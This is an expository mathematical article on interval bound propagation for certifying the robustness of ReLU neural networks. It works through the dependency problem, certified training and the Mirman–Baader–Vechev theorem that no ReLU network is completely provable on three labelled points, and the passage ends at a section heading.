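# Limits of Interval Bound Propagation for Verifying Neural Networks

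## How interval analysis bounds a network and where it loses precision

Neural network verification means proving that a network gives the right answer on every input in some region, whereas testing checks only a sample. The need for verification became clear in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. A search that is not exhaustive can miss such changes. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues give an example in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*. A standard attack, taking 200 search steps from each of 10 random starts, failed to change a network's label for a picture of a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same size limit that turned the label into "two".

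Interval bound propagation (IBP), also known as interval analysis, is one of the methods that need the least computation to prove properties of a neural network. It applies interval arithmetic, the subject of a 1966 book by Ramon Moore, to networks. Starting from a lower and an upper bound for each input, it works layer by layer, computing bounds for each neuron from those of the previous layer. A neuron's true values always lie within its bounds, but the bounds can be much wider than the true range, and IBP may then fail to prove a correct statement about the network. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that some of this loss of precision is unavoidable for networks with the common ReLU activation, even with only three labelled points on a line.

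### Networks, boxes and specifications

A ReLU network alternates affine layers with an activation function and ends with an affine layer. An affine layer turns a vector x into Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. The activation function, ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), replaces each coordinate t with max(t, 0), so negative values become zero and the rest stay the same. Each neuron has a kink, the input value at which it switches on or off. For example, ReLU(x + 2) has its kink at x = -2. Mirman and colleagues define a network more broadly, as anything built by copying values, adding them, multiplying them by constants, inserting constants and applying ReLU. Their definition includes convolutional and residual networks as well as plain layered ones.

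With two classes, the network needs only one output, f(x), and labels x as +1 if f(x) is positive and -1 if it is negative. With more classes, the network has one score per class. It classifies x correctly if the true class's score minus each other score is positive, so correctness again depends on the signs of single numbers.

The network is robust with radius r at a point x labeled +1 if f stays positive on every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most r. Those inputs form a box, a set in which each coordinate ranges independently over an interval. A specification pairs a box with a label, and it is valid if the network gives that label to every input in the box. The robust radius at x is the largest distance within which the label stays the same. For f(x) = 1 - |x|, the robust radius at 0 is 1, since f is positive at distances below 1 and zero at distance 1.

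Deciding exactly whether a specification is valid can take a lot of computation. If every neuron stays on or stays off throughout a region, the network is affine there and its extremes are easy to find. A neuron whose input can take either sign splits the region into two cases, so k such neurons can produce up to 2^k cases. Even the smallest of the three networks that Gowal and colleagues trained has about 8,300 hidden neurons on colour images. Exact verifiers use constraint solvers to skip most of the cases, but in the worst case they go through them all. Mirman and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method avoids exponential time on the hardest instances. Gowal's team allowed an exact solver ten minutes per test image before falling back on a method that needs less computation.

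### The interval rules

Interval analysis avoids the case split by keeping one box per layer. For an affine layer, describe the incoming box by its centre c and its radius ρ, a vector with one entry per coordinate, so that coordinate j ranges from c_j - ρ_j to c_j + ρ_j. The outgoing box then has

centre Wc + b and radius |W|ρ,

where |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the weights. The absolute values have a simple origin. Output i is a weighted sum of the inputs, and to make it as large as possible one moves each input to the top of its interval if its weight is positive and to the bottom if its weight is negative. Either way input j adds |W_ij|ρ_j to the output. Making the output as small as possible subtracts the same amounts.

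ReLU maps the interval [l, u] to [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)]. Because ReLU never decreases, its smallest value on an interval is at the left end and its largest is at the right end. Applying the function to both endpoints also gives the bounds for any other activation function that never decreases.

For a neuron that computes ReLU(2x - 3y + 1), with x in [0, 2] and y in [-1, 1], the centre of the input box is (1, 0) and both radii are 1. Before the activation, the centre is 2 - 0 + 1 = 3 and the radius is 2 + 3 = 5, which gives [-2, 8]. After ReLU the interval is [0, 8]. Bounding a whole network takes only two matrix multiplications per affine layer, one for the centres and one for the radii. According to Gowal and colleagues, this is about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

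If the final interval lies wholly above zero, interval analysis has confirmed the label +1 for the whole box, and if it lies wholly below zero, it has confirmed the label -1. If the interval contains zero, the result is inconclusive, because the specification may be false or the bounds may be too wide. The provable radius is the largest radius at which interval analysis can confirm the label, and it can never exceed the robust radius.

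Interval bound propagation is sound, meaning that its bounds always contain every true output. If the true values entering a layer lie in the incoming box, then the true values leaving it lie in the outgoing box, because the rule for that layer returns a box that contains the layer's output for every point of the incoming box. The same reasoning applies to each layer that follows.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) formally stated and proved this result in *TorchLean*, a framework for writing and verifying networks in the proof checker Lean. They treat a network as a graph of operations, each of which comes after the operations whose results it uses. Their theorem guarantees that if every input lies in its declared box, and the evaluation and the bound computation both return a result, then the value at every node lies in that node's box. A second theorem extends the guarantee from abstract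 tables of bounds to the procedure that computes them. Both theorems cover a fixed list of supported operations.

Bounds can be sound and still be arbitrarily wide. On 30 robustness problems for networks that read handwritten digits, the interval analysis of George and colleagues confirmed none. A method that tracks linear bounds confirmed 6 of them in Lean, and a tuned version run outside Lean reported success on 13, so at least some of the specifications that the interval analysis failed to confirm were true.

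In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove that a larger input box never gives a smaller output interval, so if interval analysis confirms a label at one radius, it also confirms that label at every smaller radius. They also note that the bounds equal the true output when the box is a single point. The error therefore comes entirely from the width of the box and how the network transforms it.

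### The dependency problem

An analysis is exact on a box if its bounds equal the smallest and largest true outputs there. Each interval rule is exact for each output coordinate, but a chain of rules may not be, because storing an intermediate result as a box can add points that cannot occur. For example, if x and y both range over [-1, 1] and one layer computes u = x + y and v = x - y, then u and v each range over [-2, 2]. The possible pairs (u, v) fill a diamond of area 8, but interval analysis keeps the smallest box containing it, a square of area 16. The square's corner (2, 2) would require x = 2 and y = 0, which is outside the input range. If the next layer computes u + v, which equals 2x, the true range is [-2, 2], but interval analysis returns [-4, 4].

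For two affine layers with weights V and then W, and no activation between them, the true output radius is |WV|ρ, while interval analysis gives |W||V|ρ. The interval radius is never smaller, and it is larger wherever positive and negative terms cancel in the product WV, because interval analysis takes absolute values before multiplying, which removes the cancellation.

This has long been known in interval arithmetic as the dependency problem. When a variable appears twice in a calculation, the interval rules let each appearance range over its interval separately, although both must have the same value. For example, x - x is 0 for every x in [0, 1], but the rules give [0, 1] - [0, 1] = [-1, 1], as Baader and colleagues point out. For x² - x on the same interval, Csendes (2024), in *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks*, computes [-1, 1], which is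 eight times as wide as the true range of [-0.25, 0].

A ReLU network never multiplies one input by another, so interval analysis loses precision only when a neuron adds quantities that depend on the same input. This can happen with just one hidden layer. Csendes gives the example ReLU(x) - ReLU(x), which is zero everywhere, but for which interval analysis returns [-1, 1] on [0, 1]. The bounds are loose because the two terms have opposite signs. ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) also uses x twice, but both terms reach their maximum at the same x, so the bounds [0, 2] are exact. If no weight is negative, a neuron's value never decreases when an input increases. Every lower bound is then reached at the lowest corner of the input box and every upper bound at the highest, so interval analysis gives exact bounds.

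Some of the loss is easy to avoid by multiplying the matrices of consecutive affine layers together before computing any bounds. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of the network, where the last layer computes the class scores and the specification compares them. Suppose a neuron z ranges over [1, 3] and the two scores are 2z and z. Bounding the scores separately gives [2, 6] and [1, 3], so the lower bound on their difference is -1. Subtracting first gives z, which is at least 1, and this proves that the first score is always higher.

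The same repair works across a ReLU layer if none of its neurons has its kink inside the box, since the network is then affine there. How often that happens depends on the size of the box. For a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, Csendes counted the digit images for which the input interval of at least one ReLU neuron contained zero. He found 310 when the intervals had width 0.001 and 9,178 when they had width 0.1, so multiplying out would rarely have been enough at the larger width.

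### Expressions that use each variable once

Moore showed in 1966 that interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a rational expression over ordinary real numbers if each variable occurs at most once and there is no division by zero, as Walster (2001) states in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*. When two parts of an expression share no variable, each can take any value in its range regardless of the other, so the box has no impossible corners like those in the diamond example. Lorkowski, Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *Every Function Computable by an Arithmetic SUE Expression...*, note that computing an exact range is NP-hard in general and name single-use expressions as one of the cases where a feasible method exists.

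Rewriting an expression can therefore remove the error. In *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*, Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta rewrite x/(x + y), in which x occurs twice, as 1/(1 + y/x), in which it occurs once. With both variables in [1, 2], the first form gives [1/4, 1] and the second gives [1/3, 2/3], which is the true range.

Some functions cannot be written in any form for which interval analysis gives the exact range, and which functions these are depends on the operations allowed. Kosheleva and colleagues report that x² is one of them when only the usual arithmetic operations are available. Adding a dedicated rule for powers makes x² exact, but x³ - xy still has no exact form. Their proof lets x range over [0, 1] and fixes y at a single number between 1 and 3. The true minimum is then -(2/3)y√(y/3), which contains a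 square root. Every interval rule in their list computes its endpoints by piecewise rational formulas, and no chain of such formulas produces a square root.

ReLU networks with one input run into a restriction much sooner. A network that uses its input x only once must be a chain of steps that scale x, add a constant, apply ReLU, scale again, and so on. Each step either never decreases or never increases as its input grows, so the same is true of the whole chain. Such a network can tell small numbers from large ones, but it cannot give a positive label to a point in the middle and negative labels on both sides. Any network that does so has to use x at least twice, so Moore's theorem no longer guarantees that its interval bounds are exact.

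### One function written two ways

The tent function 1 - |x| is the simplest function with that middle peak. It is positive between -1 and 1 and negative outside, and its robust radius at 0 is 1. One way to write it as a ReLU network is

1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x).

On the box [-r, r], each of the two ReLU terms ranges over [0, r], so interval analysis returns [1 - 2r, 1]. The true range is [1 - r, 1]. The upper bound is right, but the output could reach the lower bound only if both terms equaled r, which would require x to be both r and -r. Interval analysis can confirm that the output is positive only if 1 - 2r is above zero, so the provable radius is 1/2, half the robust radius.

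On the interval from -2 to 2, a second network computes the same function:

-1 + ReLU(x + 2) - 2 ReLU(x).

This gives the correct values at x = 0, where -1 + 2 - 0 = 1, and at x = 1, where -1 + 3 - 2 = 0. On [-r, r], for r up to 2, the first ReLU term ranges over [2 - r, 2 + r] and the term 2 ReLU(x) over [0, 2r]. The output interval is therefore [1 - 3r, 1 + r], whose upper bound is also too high, and the provable radius drops to 1/3.

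| Radius r | True minimum | Lower bound, first network | Lower bound, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | -0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | -0.2 | -0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | -0.8 | -1.7 |

At radius 0.4, interval analysis confirms the specification for one network but not the other, although both give the same output for every input in this box.

The second network also has looser bounds than the first near x = 2, where its function has no kink. Both of its neurons are active there and it computes 1 - x, so on [2 - r, 2 + r] its output ranges over [-1 - r, -1 + r]. Interval analysis adds a radius of r from one neuron to a radius of 2r from the other and returns [-1 - 3r, -1 + 3r]. The first network has only one active neuron there, and its bounds are exact.

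Adding K ReLU(x + 2) - K ReLU(x + 2) to the first network changes no output, but it lowers the bound on [-r, r] by a further 2Kr and reduces the provable radius to 1/(2 + 2K). A large enough K makes this radius arbitrarily small. The provable radius therefore depends on the network's particular neurons and weights, not just on the function it computes.

Choosing a different network for the same function can also tighten the bounds. Baader and colleagues give two networks for the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, decreases linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0. On [0, 1], interval analysis returns [0, 3/2] for one network and the exact range [0, 1] for the other. Because this function never increases, it can be computed by the chain ReLU(1 - ReLU(x)), which uses x only once, so interval analysis gives exact bounds on every box. No such chain exists for the tent function, which rises and then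 falls.

### Training for provable robustness

In practice nobody rewrites a large network by hand. Ordinarily trained networks do badly under these methods, and Mirman and colleagues remark that verifiers can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail. Certified training addresses this by choosing weights that give tight bounds. It minimises a computed upper bound on the worst error within a box around each training example, rather than only the error on the example itself.

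In the version by Gowal and colleagues, interval analysis first bounds the score of every class over the box. The training procedure then forms a pessimistic set of scores, with the true class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The loss for these scores is at least as large as the loss for any input in the box, because the loss grows when the true class scores lower or another class scores higher. The total loss is

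κ × (loss on the example itself) + (1 - κ) × (loss on the pessimistic scores).

Training starts with κ = 1 and radius 0, which is ordinary training, and moves gradually to κ = 1/2 and the full radius. Gowal's team found that training was stable only if the radius grew slowly. The interval rules consist of matrix products, absolute values and maxima, so gradient descent can adjust the weights through the bounds as it does through the outputs. Training can lower this loss by improving the network's classification, and also by finding weights that compute much the same function but give tighter interval bounds.

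Training of this kind can succeed only if a suitable ReLU network exists. For a given set of labelled points, such a network would allow interval analysis to confirm every specification that a robust classifier of those points could satisfy. The provable radius of 1/2 for the first tent network does not show that none exists, since a deeper or wider network might do better. A proof that none exists has to cover every architecture and every choice of weights.

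## Three labelled points that no ReLU network can fully certify

Mirman and colleagues found such a proof for a dataset of three points on a line. The points -2 and 2 have the label -1, and the point 0 has the label +1. Interval analysis fails to confirm at least one of the robustness statements that a perfect classifier of these points would satisfy, whatever the ReLU network's size, shape and weights. Which statement it fails on depends on the network, so the theorem does not rule out confirming any one of them on some other network.

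### Complete provability

Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so boxes of radius below 1 around the three points don't meet. At radius 1, the boxes touch at the inputs -1 and 1, and a classifier would have to give these inputs both labels. At best, a classifier can therefore give the right label throughout every box of radius below 1.

For a general dataset, let δ be half the smallest distance between two points, where distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. Mirman and colleagues call a network completely v-robust if, for every ε below vδ, it gives every input within ε of a data point that point's label. The network is completely v-provable if interval analysis also proves this for every such ε and every data point. "Completely provable" without a number means v = 1. For the three points, δ is 1, and no feed-forward ReLU network is completely provable.

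Robustness alone is easy to achieve. Mirman and colleagues show that for any finite set of labelled points on a line, some ReLU network with one hidden layer is completely robust. They put a tent of height 1 over each positive point and an upside-down tent over each negative point. Each tent uses three neurons and falls to zero at a distance equal to the smallest gap between points. For -2, 0 and 2, the tents sum to 1 - |x| between -2 and 2, and the robust radius is 1 at all three points. But on [-r, r], interval analysis of the nine neurons gives a lower bound of 1 - 4r, so the provable radius at 0 is only 1/4, half that of the two-neuron network for the same function.

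Three is the smallest number of points on a line for which complete provability can fail. For two points with different labels, an affine function that crosses zero halfway between them is completely provable, because interval bounds for an affine function of one input are exact. With three points, the difficulty comes from a label that changes and then changes back. If the points -2, 0 and 2 had the labels -, - and +, the function x - 1 would be completely provable.

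Adding inputs does not remove this limit. Suppose the three points are (-2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0) in the plane. Fixing the second input at 0 turns any network on the plane into a ReLU network with one input, which cannot be completely provable. Letting the second input vary again only widens the interval bounds. The same argument works for any number of extra inputs.

### Equal outputs at -1 and 1

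If a network is not completely robust for the three points, it mislabels some input at a distance less than 1 from one of them. The corresponding robustness statement is then false, and interval analysis cannot confirm it because the analysis is sound. Only completely robust networks remain to be considered.

Let f be such a network. Its output is negative for every x between -3 and -1, and positive for every x between -1 and 1. ReLU networks are continuous, so if f(-1) were positive, f would also be positive slightly to the left of -1, where it has to be negative, and if f(-1) were negative, f would also be negative slightly to the right, where it has to be positive. So f(-1) = 0, and the same reasoning gives f(1) = 0.

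The output is thus 0 at -1 and 1, and nonzero everywhere between them. To prove the result, it is enough to find a box strictly between -1 and 1 on which the interval bounds still include 0.

### The theorem behind the result

Mirman and colleagues derive the existence of this box from a more general theorem that uses the relative interior of a box. A point is in the relative interior if each of its coordinates lies strictly between the box's lower and upper bounds, or equals them where the two bounds are the same. For example, the relative interior of [-1, 1] is the set of numbers strictly between -1 and 1, and the relative interior of a single point is the point itself.

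The second case accounts for inactive neurons. If a neuron outputs 0 for every input under consideration, the activations lie in a flat box such as [-1, 1] × {0}. This box has no interior in the plane, but its relative interior consists of the points (t, 0) with -1 < t < 1. Below, a set lies "strictly inside" a box if it is contained in the box's relative interior.

Because boxes can be flat, a set that is strictly inside one box need not be strictly inside a larger box containing the first. For example, the point 1 is strictly inside {1} but not strictly inside [0, 1]. We therefore have to keep track of exact hulls at each step of the proof.

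Let f be a ReLU network with any number of inputs and outputs, and let f#(B) be the box of outputs that interval analysis returns for f on an input box B. Suppose f maps every point in a non-empty compact set N to the same output y. (Compact means closed and bounded, so every finite set is compact.) Then, by the theorem, there is a box M strictly inside the hull of N such that f#(M) contains y.

For the three points, take N = {-1, 1} and y = 0. The hull of N is [-1, 1], so M is an interval [a, b] with -1 < a ≤ b < 1, and 0 lies in f#([a, b]). This interval may not be centred at 0, so let r be the larger of |a| and |b|, which is below 1. The box [-r, r] contains [a, b], and enlarging an input box never shrinks the output interval, so f#([-r, r]) also contains 0. Therefore, for every completely robust network, f is positive on some box [-r, r] around the middle point, but interval analysis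 cannot confirm it.

### The inversion lemma

The proof of the theorem works backwards from the output to the input, using what Mirman and colleagues call the inversion lemma. Let h be a ReLU network and X a non-empty compact set of inputs. For every box Y strictly inside the hull of h(X), there is a box X' strictly inside the hull of X such that Y ⊆ h#(X'). The box Y may contain outputs that h never produces.

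A ReLU network is a finite combination of a few basic operations, so the proof can proceed by induction, checking each operation and each way of combining smaller networks.

**Copying** is the step h(x) = (x, x). The hull of its outputs is a square with the hull of X along both sides. Both sides of the box Y are strictly inside the hull of X, so the smallest interval X' that contains them is too. The interval rule for copying takes X' to the square X' × X', which contains Y. This step loses the information that the two copies are equal.

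**Multiplying by a non-zero constant.** Dividing Y by the constant gives X'.

**Inserting a constant.** The only output is the constant, so any single point strictly inside the hull of X, such as its centre, works.

**ReLU.** Suppose X ranges from l to u. If u is positive and l < u, the outputs range from max(l, 0) to u, and Y lies strictly between these two numbers, so all of Y is positive. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so Y itself can serve as X'. If u is zero or negative, the only output is 0, and the centre of the hull can serve as X'. If X is a single point, so is Y, and we don't need to find an X'.

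**Addition, h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂.** Let the hull of X have centre (a, b) and radii s and t. The sum of its two sides is an interval with centre a + b and radius s + t. Let Y have centre m and radius q. When the sums in X are not all equal, Y lies strictly inside this interval, so |m - a - b| + q < s + t. The box X' comes from sharing out the shift m - a - b and the radius q between the two coordinates in proportion to s and t:

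- the first coordinate has centre a + s(m - a - b)/(s + t) and radius sq/(s + t);
- the second has centre b + t(m - a - b)/(s + t) and radius tq/(s + t).

Adding the two centres gives m, and adding the two radii gives q, so the interval rule returns exactly Y. By the inequality above, each coordinate also stays strictly inside its side of the hull, or equals that side's only value if the side has no width. If all the sums in X are equal, Y is that single number, and X' can be the centre of the hull, for a reason that reappears in the proof of the theorem.

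When two networks run side by side, each on its own inputs, the lemma applies to each one separately. The product of the two resulting boxes is strictly inside the hull of X.

If h applies a network p and then a network q, the lemma for q gives a box H strictly inside the hull of p(X), with Y ⊆ q#(H). The lemma for p then gives a box X' strictly inside the hull of X, with H ⊆ p#(X'). Since a larger box never gives tighter bounds, Y ⊆ q#(H) ⊆ q#(p#(X')).

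### The induction and the addition step

The theorem follows from a second induction over the same operations. Most cases are easy. Copying and multiplying by a non-zero constant never send two different inputs to the same output, so N is a single point and M can be that point. For a constant function, M can be the centre of the hull of N. For ReLU, a positive output y can come only from the input y, so N is again a single point. If y = 0, every point in N is zero or negative, so the centre of its hull is too, and ReLU maps that centre to 0. For two networks side by side, M is the product of the boxes for the two parts.

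Addition is where interval analysis can count an output that no input produces. Suppose every pair in N adds up to y. If the first numbers in these pairs range from p to q, the second numbers range from y - q to y - p, because each is y minus the first. The centre of the hull is

((p + q)/2, y - (p + q)/2),

and its coordinates also add up to y. M can be this single point, which is strictly inside the hull whatever the hull's shape.

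The centre need not belong to N. Inside a larger network, earlier layers compute both coordinates of each pair from a common input, and there may be no input that produces the pair at the centre. Interval analysis keeps only the range of each coordinate, so it cannot exclude that pair.

In the last case, f applies a network h and then a network g, and g maps every point of h(N) to y. By the induction hypothesis for g, there is a box M' strictly inside the hull of h(N) with y ∈ g#(M'). By the inversion lemma for h, there is a box M strictly inside the hull of N with M' ⊆ h#(M). Therefore f#(M) = g#(h#(M)) contains y.

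The induction holds for any number of operations, so a network cannot avoid the result by adding depth, width, skip connections or convolutions. Only the ReLU case of the induction depends on the activation function, and Mirman and colleagues note that the argument carries over to bounded activations that are monotone (never decreasing, or never increasing), but not to the absolute value. The distance between M and the edges of the hull depends on the weights and can be arbitrarily small.

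### The proof on two tent networks

The two neurons in the network 1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) have the values (0, 1) at x = -1 and (1, 0) at x = 1. Both pairs add up to 1, so the network outputs 0 at both inputs. The hull of the two pairs is the unit square, and the coordinates of its centre, (1/2, 1/2), also add up to 1. No input produces this pair, because at least one neuron always outputs 0.

We now apply the inversion lemma to go from the centre back to an input box. Since 1/2 is positive, both ReLU neurons must receive 1/2. The first neuron receives x and the second receives -x, so one copy of the input must be 1/2 and the other -1/2. M is the smallest interval containing both, [-1/2, 1/2]. On this box the interval lower bound on the output is 0, which agrees with the provable radius of 1/2 found earlier.

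For the second tent network, -1 + ReLU(x + 2) - 2 ReLU(x), the box is off centre. The terms ReLU(x + 2) and -2 ReLU(x) have the values (1, 0) at x = -1 and (3, -2) at x = 1, so the centre of the hull is (2, -1). The first term equals 2 at x = 0 and the second equals -1 at x = 1/2, so M is [0, 1/2]. Interval analysis on M returns [0, 3/2], although the true minimum is 1/2.

The smallest box around 0 that contains [0, 1/2] is again [-1/2, 1/2], so the proof shows that the provable radius of this network is at most 1/2. The actual provable radius is 1/3. The bound can be loose because the proof gives a box on which interval analysis fails, but not necessarily the smallest one.

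### Networks with a provable radius close to 1

Flattening the top of the tent moves the provable radius towards 1. For any c from 0 to just below 1, let

f(x) = 1 - [ReLU(x - c) + ReLU(-x - c)]/(1 - c).

This function equals 1 between -c and c. On either side it falls linearly at rate 1/(1 - c), reaching 0 at -1 and 1. When c = 0, it is the first tent network. The robust radius at 0 is 1 for every c.

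On a box [-r, r] with r at most c, both neurons are off and interval analysis returns exactly 1. For larger r, each ReLU term has the range [0, r - c], so the lower bound on the output is 1 - 2(r - c)/(1 - c), while the true minimum is 1 - (r - c)/(1 - c). The lower bound is positive as long as r is below (1 + c)/2, so the provable radius at 0 is (1 + c)/2. Applying the proof to these networks gives the box with the same radius, because both ReLU terms equal (1 - c)/2 at the centre of the hull.

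| c | Slope of the sides | Provable radius at 0 | Lower bound at r = 0.96 | True minimum at r = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | -0.92 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | -0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 1 | 1 |

For inputs less than 1 away from the outer point 2, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so the bounds are exact and the provable radius is 1. The same holds at -2 with the neurons swapped. In Mirman and colleagues' terms, the network with parameter c is completely v-provable for v = (1 + c)/2. Complete v-provability is therefore possible for every v below 1, and the theorem excludes only v = 1.

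For every radius r below 1, interval analysis can confirm the right labels at all three points if the network is chosen to suit r. The network above works with any c larger than 2r - 1. But no single network works for every radius below 1, because for each network there is such a radius at which interval analysis fails to confirm the right label at one of the points.

Someone who needs robustness at radius 0.9, and fixes that radius before choosing the network, can use c = 0.9. The theorem rules out a single network for which interval analysis confirms every radius in the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, and so on.

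In this family, a larger provable radius requires steeper sides. The provable radius falls short of 1 by (1 - c)/2, which is 1 divided by twice the slope, so a provable radius of 0.999 requires a slope of 500. These slopes are comparable because the output at 0 is always 1. Otherwise, multiplying the output by 10 would make the sides ten times steeper without changing any radius. As c approaches 1, the sides become vertical. A function with vertical sides would jump from 1 to a negative value, which no ReLU network can do.

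The theorem does not cover slopes, and other networks may reach the same radii differently. In 2019 Baader and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function with interval bounds arbitrarily close to its true range. For the function 1 - |x| and an error of at most 0.01 in the bounds, such a network has a provable radius of at least 0.99 at 0. Their result provides a network for each positive error, but complete provability for the three points requires the error to shrink to zero as the radius approaches 1.

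### The wording of the 2021 and 2022 abstracts

Mirman and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2021 preprint that for every network that classifies three points, there is a valid specification over those points that intervals cannot prove. As in the theorem, the specification can depend on the network. But the sentence doesn't say what counts as a specification over the points, and it is too strong for boxes centred on a data point.

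Consider the network

1 - ReLU(-x) - 2 ReLU(x - 1).

The network outputs -1, 1 and -1 at the points -2, 0 and 2, so it classifies them correctly. Its output is zero at -1 and 1.5. On a box [-r, r] with r at most 1, the second neuron is inactive and the lower bound is exactly 1 - r, so the provable radius at 0 equals the robust radius of 1. The bounds around -2 and 2 are also exact, with radii of 1 and 1/2. Interval analysis therefore confirms every valid specification whose box is centred at one of the three points. The network is still not completely provable, because it mislabels inputs between 1 and 1.5, which are less than 1 away from the point 2.

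The abstract's claim becomes true for every network that labels the points -, + and - if the boxes may be off centre. For the network above, the output on [-0.9, 1.4] is at least 0.1, but the interval lower bound is -0.7. In general, the set N can consist of the output's nearest zeros on either side of 0. The theorem then gives a box strictly between these zeros where the interval bounds include 0. Enlarging this box until it contains the point 0 gives a valid specification that interval analysis cannot confirm.

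For the journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2022) rewrote the abstract around the general theorem. The new abstract omits the number three and the separate result for one hidden layer, and states that "non-invertible functions can not be built such that interval analysis is precise everywhere". It also describes a paradox: every dataset has a robust classifier, but for some simple datasets no classifier is provably robust with interval analysis.

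The first statement is too broad if "non-invertible" has its usual meaning, that two inputs can share an output. ReLU(x) is non-invertible because it sends all negative numbers to 0, but interval analysis is exact for it on every box. Interval analysis is also exact for x + y, which is non-invertible because it has the same value at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The second statement omits the radius. The dataset -2, 0, 2 has a provably robust classifier at any single radius below 1, so the paradox arises only when one classifier must be provably robust at all these radii.

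The theorem is consistent with these examples. It guarantees that the interval bounds on M include y, which is an error only if y lies outside the true range on M. For ReLU(x), with N = {-2, -1} and y = 0, the box M can be the single point -1.5, where the output is 0. The bounds lose precision when the function moves away from y between the points of N and comes back. For |x|, with N = {-1, 1} and y = 1, the box M lies strictly between -1 and 1, so the true maximum on M is below 1, but the interval bounds include 1.

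Every continuous function of one input that is not monotone contains such a detour. If the function rises and later falls, it takes an output slightly below its peak on both sides of the peak, and it stays above that output between the nearest such inputs on either side. By the theorem, no ReLU network for this function has exact interval bounds on every box. The same argument, with the inequalities reversed, applies to a function that falls and then rises.

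Conversely, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that every monotone piecewise linear function on an interval has a ReLU network whose interval bounds are exact on every box. A ReLU network can therefore compute a continuous piecewise linear function on an interval with exact interval bounds if and only if the function is monotone.

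## The limit for networks with one hidden layer

The 2021 preprint by Mirman and colleagues contains a second theorem that excludes fixed radii such as 0.5 or 0.1, whereas the three-point theorem excludes no single radius below 1. The second theorem needs more points and applies only to networks with one hidden layer, though that layer can have any number of neurons. It also requires the network's outputs to meet a size condition that most definitions of classification leave out.

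### Rows of flips

Mirman and colleagues call the point 2i with the label (-1)^i a flip. A row of k flips consists of the points 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 2k, with alternating labels starting at -1. The first three flips are the three-point dataset moved four units to the right.

Their definition of a provably robust classifier for k flips at radius a sets two conditions for every flip:

- on the box of radius a around the flip, the interval bounds lie wholly on the label's side of zero;
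- at the flip itself, the output is exactly the label, +1 or -1.

The second condition fixes every margin at 1, where the margin is the distance of the output from zero on the correct side. Elsewhere in the preprint, the label depends only on the sign of the output, and the definition of complete provability does not involve margins.

The theorem states that for any radius a with 0 < a ≤ 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer meets both conditions for ⌈2/a⌉ + 5 or more flips, where ⌈2/a⌉ is 2/a rounded up to a whole number. At radius 0.5, for example, this rules out nine or more flips.

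### The interval output of one hidden layer

A network with one input, one hidden layer and one output has the form

f(x) = Σ M_i ReLU(N_i x + b_i) + d.

On the box [x - a, x + a], interval analysis returns an interval with

centre ½ [f(x - a) + f(x + a)] and

half-width ½ Σ |M_i| · |ReLU(N_i(x + a) + b_i) - ReLU(N_i(x - a) + b_i)|.

Each neuron either never decreases or never increases as x grows, so it takes its smallest and largest values at the two ends of the box. The centre of its interval is the mean of those two values. The centre of the output interval is the weighted sum of these means plus d, which equals the mean of f at the two ends. The width of the output interval is the sum of the neurons' interval widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its output weight, so the widths cannot cancel.

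For the tent network 1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) on [-r, r], the centre is 1 - r and the half-width is r, which gives the same interval as before.

The centre depends only on the function, while the half-width also depends on the neurons that compute that function. Interval analysis confirms the label +1 exactly when the centre is larger than the half-width. Rewriting a network with one hidden layer can therefore help only by reducing the half-width.

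A neuron that is off throughout the box adds nothing to the half-width, and a neuron that is active throughout adds a|M_i N_i|. The factor |M_i N_i|, which we call the neuron's slope change, is the amount by which the slope of f changes at the neuron's kink. The neuron is active to the right of its kink if N_i is positive and to the left if N_i is negative. Each kink therefore widens the interval bounds on every box on one side of it, however far away the box is. A network with only one hidden layer has no later ReLU to remove that width.

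### Robustness without a proof

One hidden layer is enough to classify any number of flips robustly, as the network that Mirman and colleagues build from tents does. If δ is the smallest distance between two points, this network is the sum over all points x_i, with labels l_i, of

l_i [ReLU((x - x_i + δ)/δ) - ReLU(2(x - x_i)/δ) + ReLU((x - x_i - δ)/δ)].

Each bracketed term is a tent function. For flips, δ is 2, and the output moves in straight lines between -1 and 1, crossing zero halfway between neighbouring points. Every flip has margin 1 and a robust radius of at least 1.

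The radius that interval analysis can prove shrinks with each flip added to the row. To the right of a tent, all three of its neurons are active and their outputs cancel to zero. Their slope changes have sizes 1/2, 1 and 1/2, so on a box of radius a, interval analysis adds [-2a, 2a] to the output interval, although the exact contribution is 0. Adding up the contributions at the last of k flips gives a provable radius of 1/(2k - 1/2). This is about 0.18 for three flips, 0.051 for ten and 0.020 for 25, while the robust radius stays at 1.

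Other networks that compute the same function do better, since some of their neurons can have their active side on the left. The theorem bounds how well any such network can do when the margins are fixed.

### Mirman and colleagues' proof by accumulated imprecision

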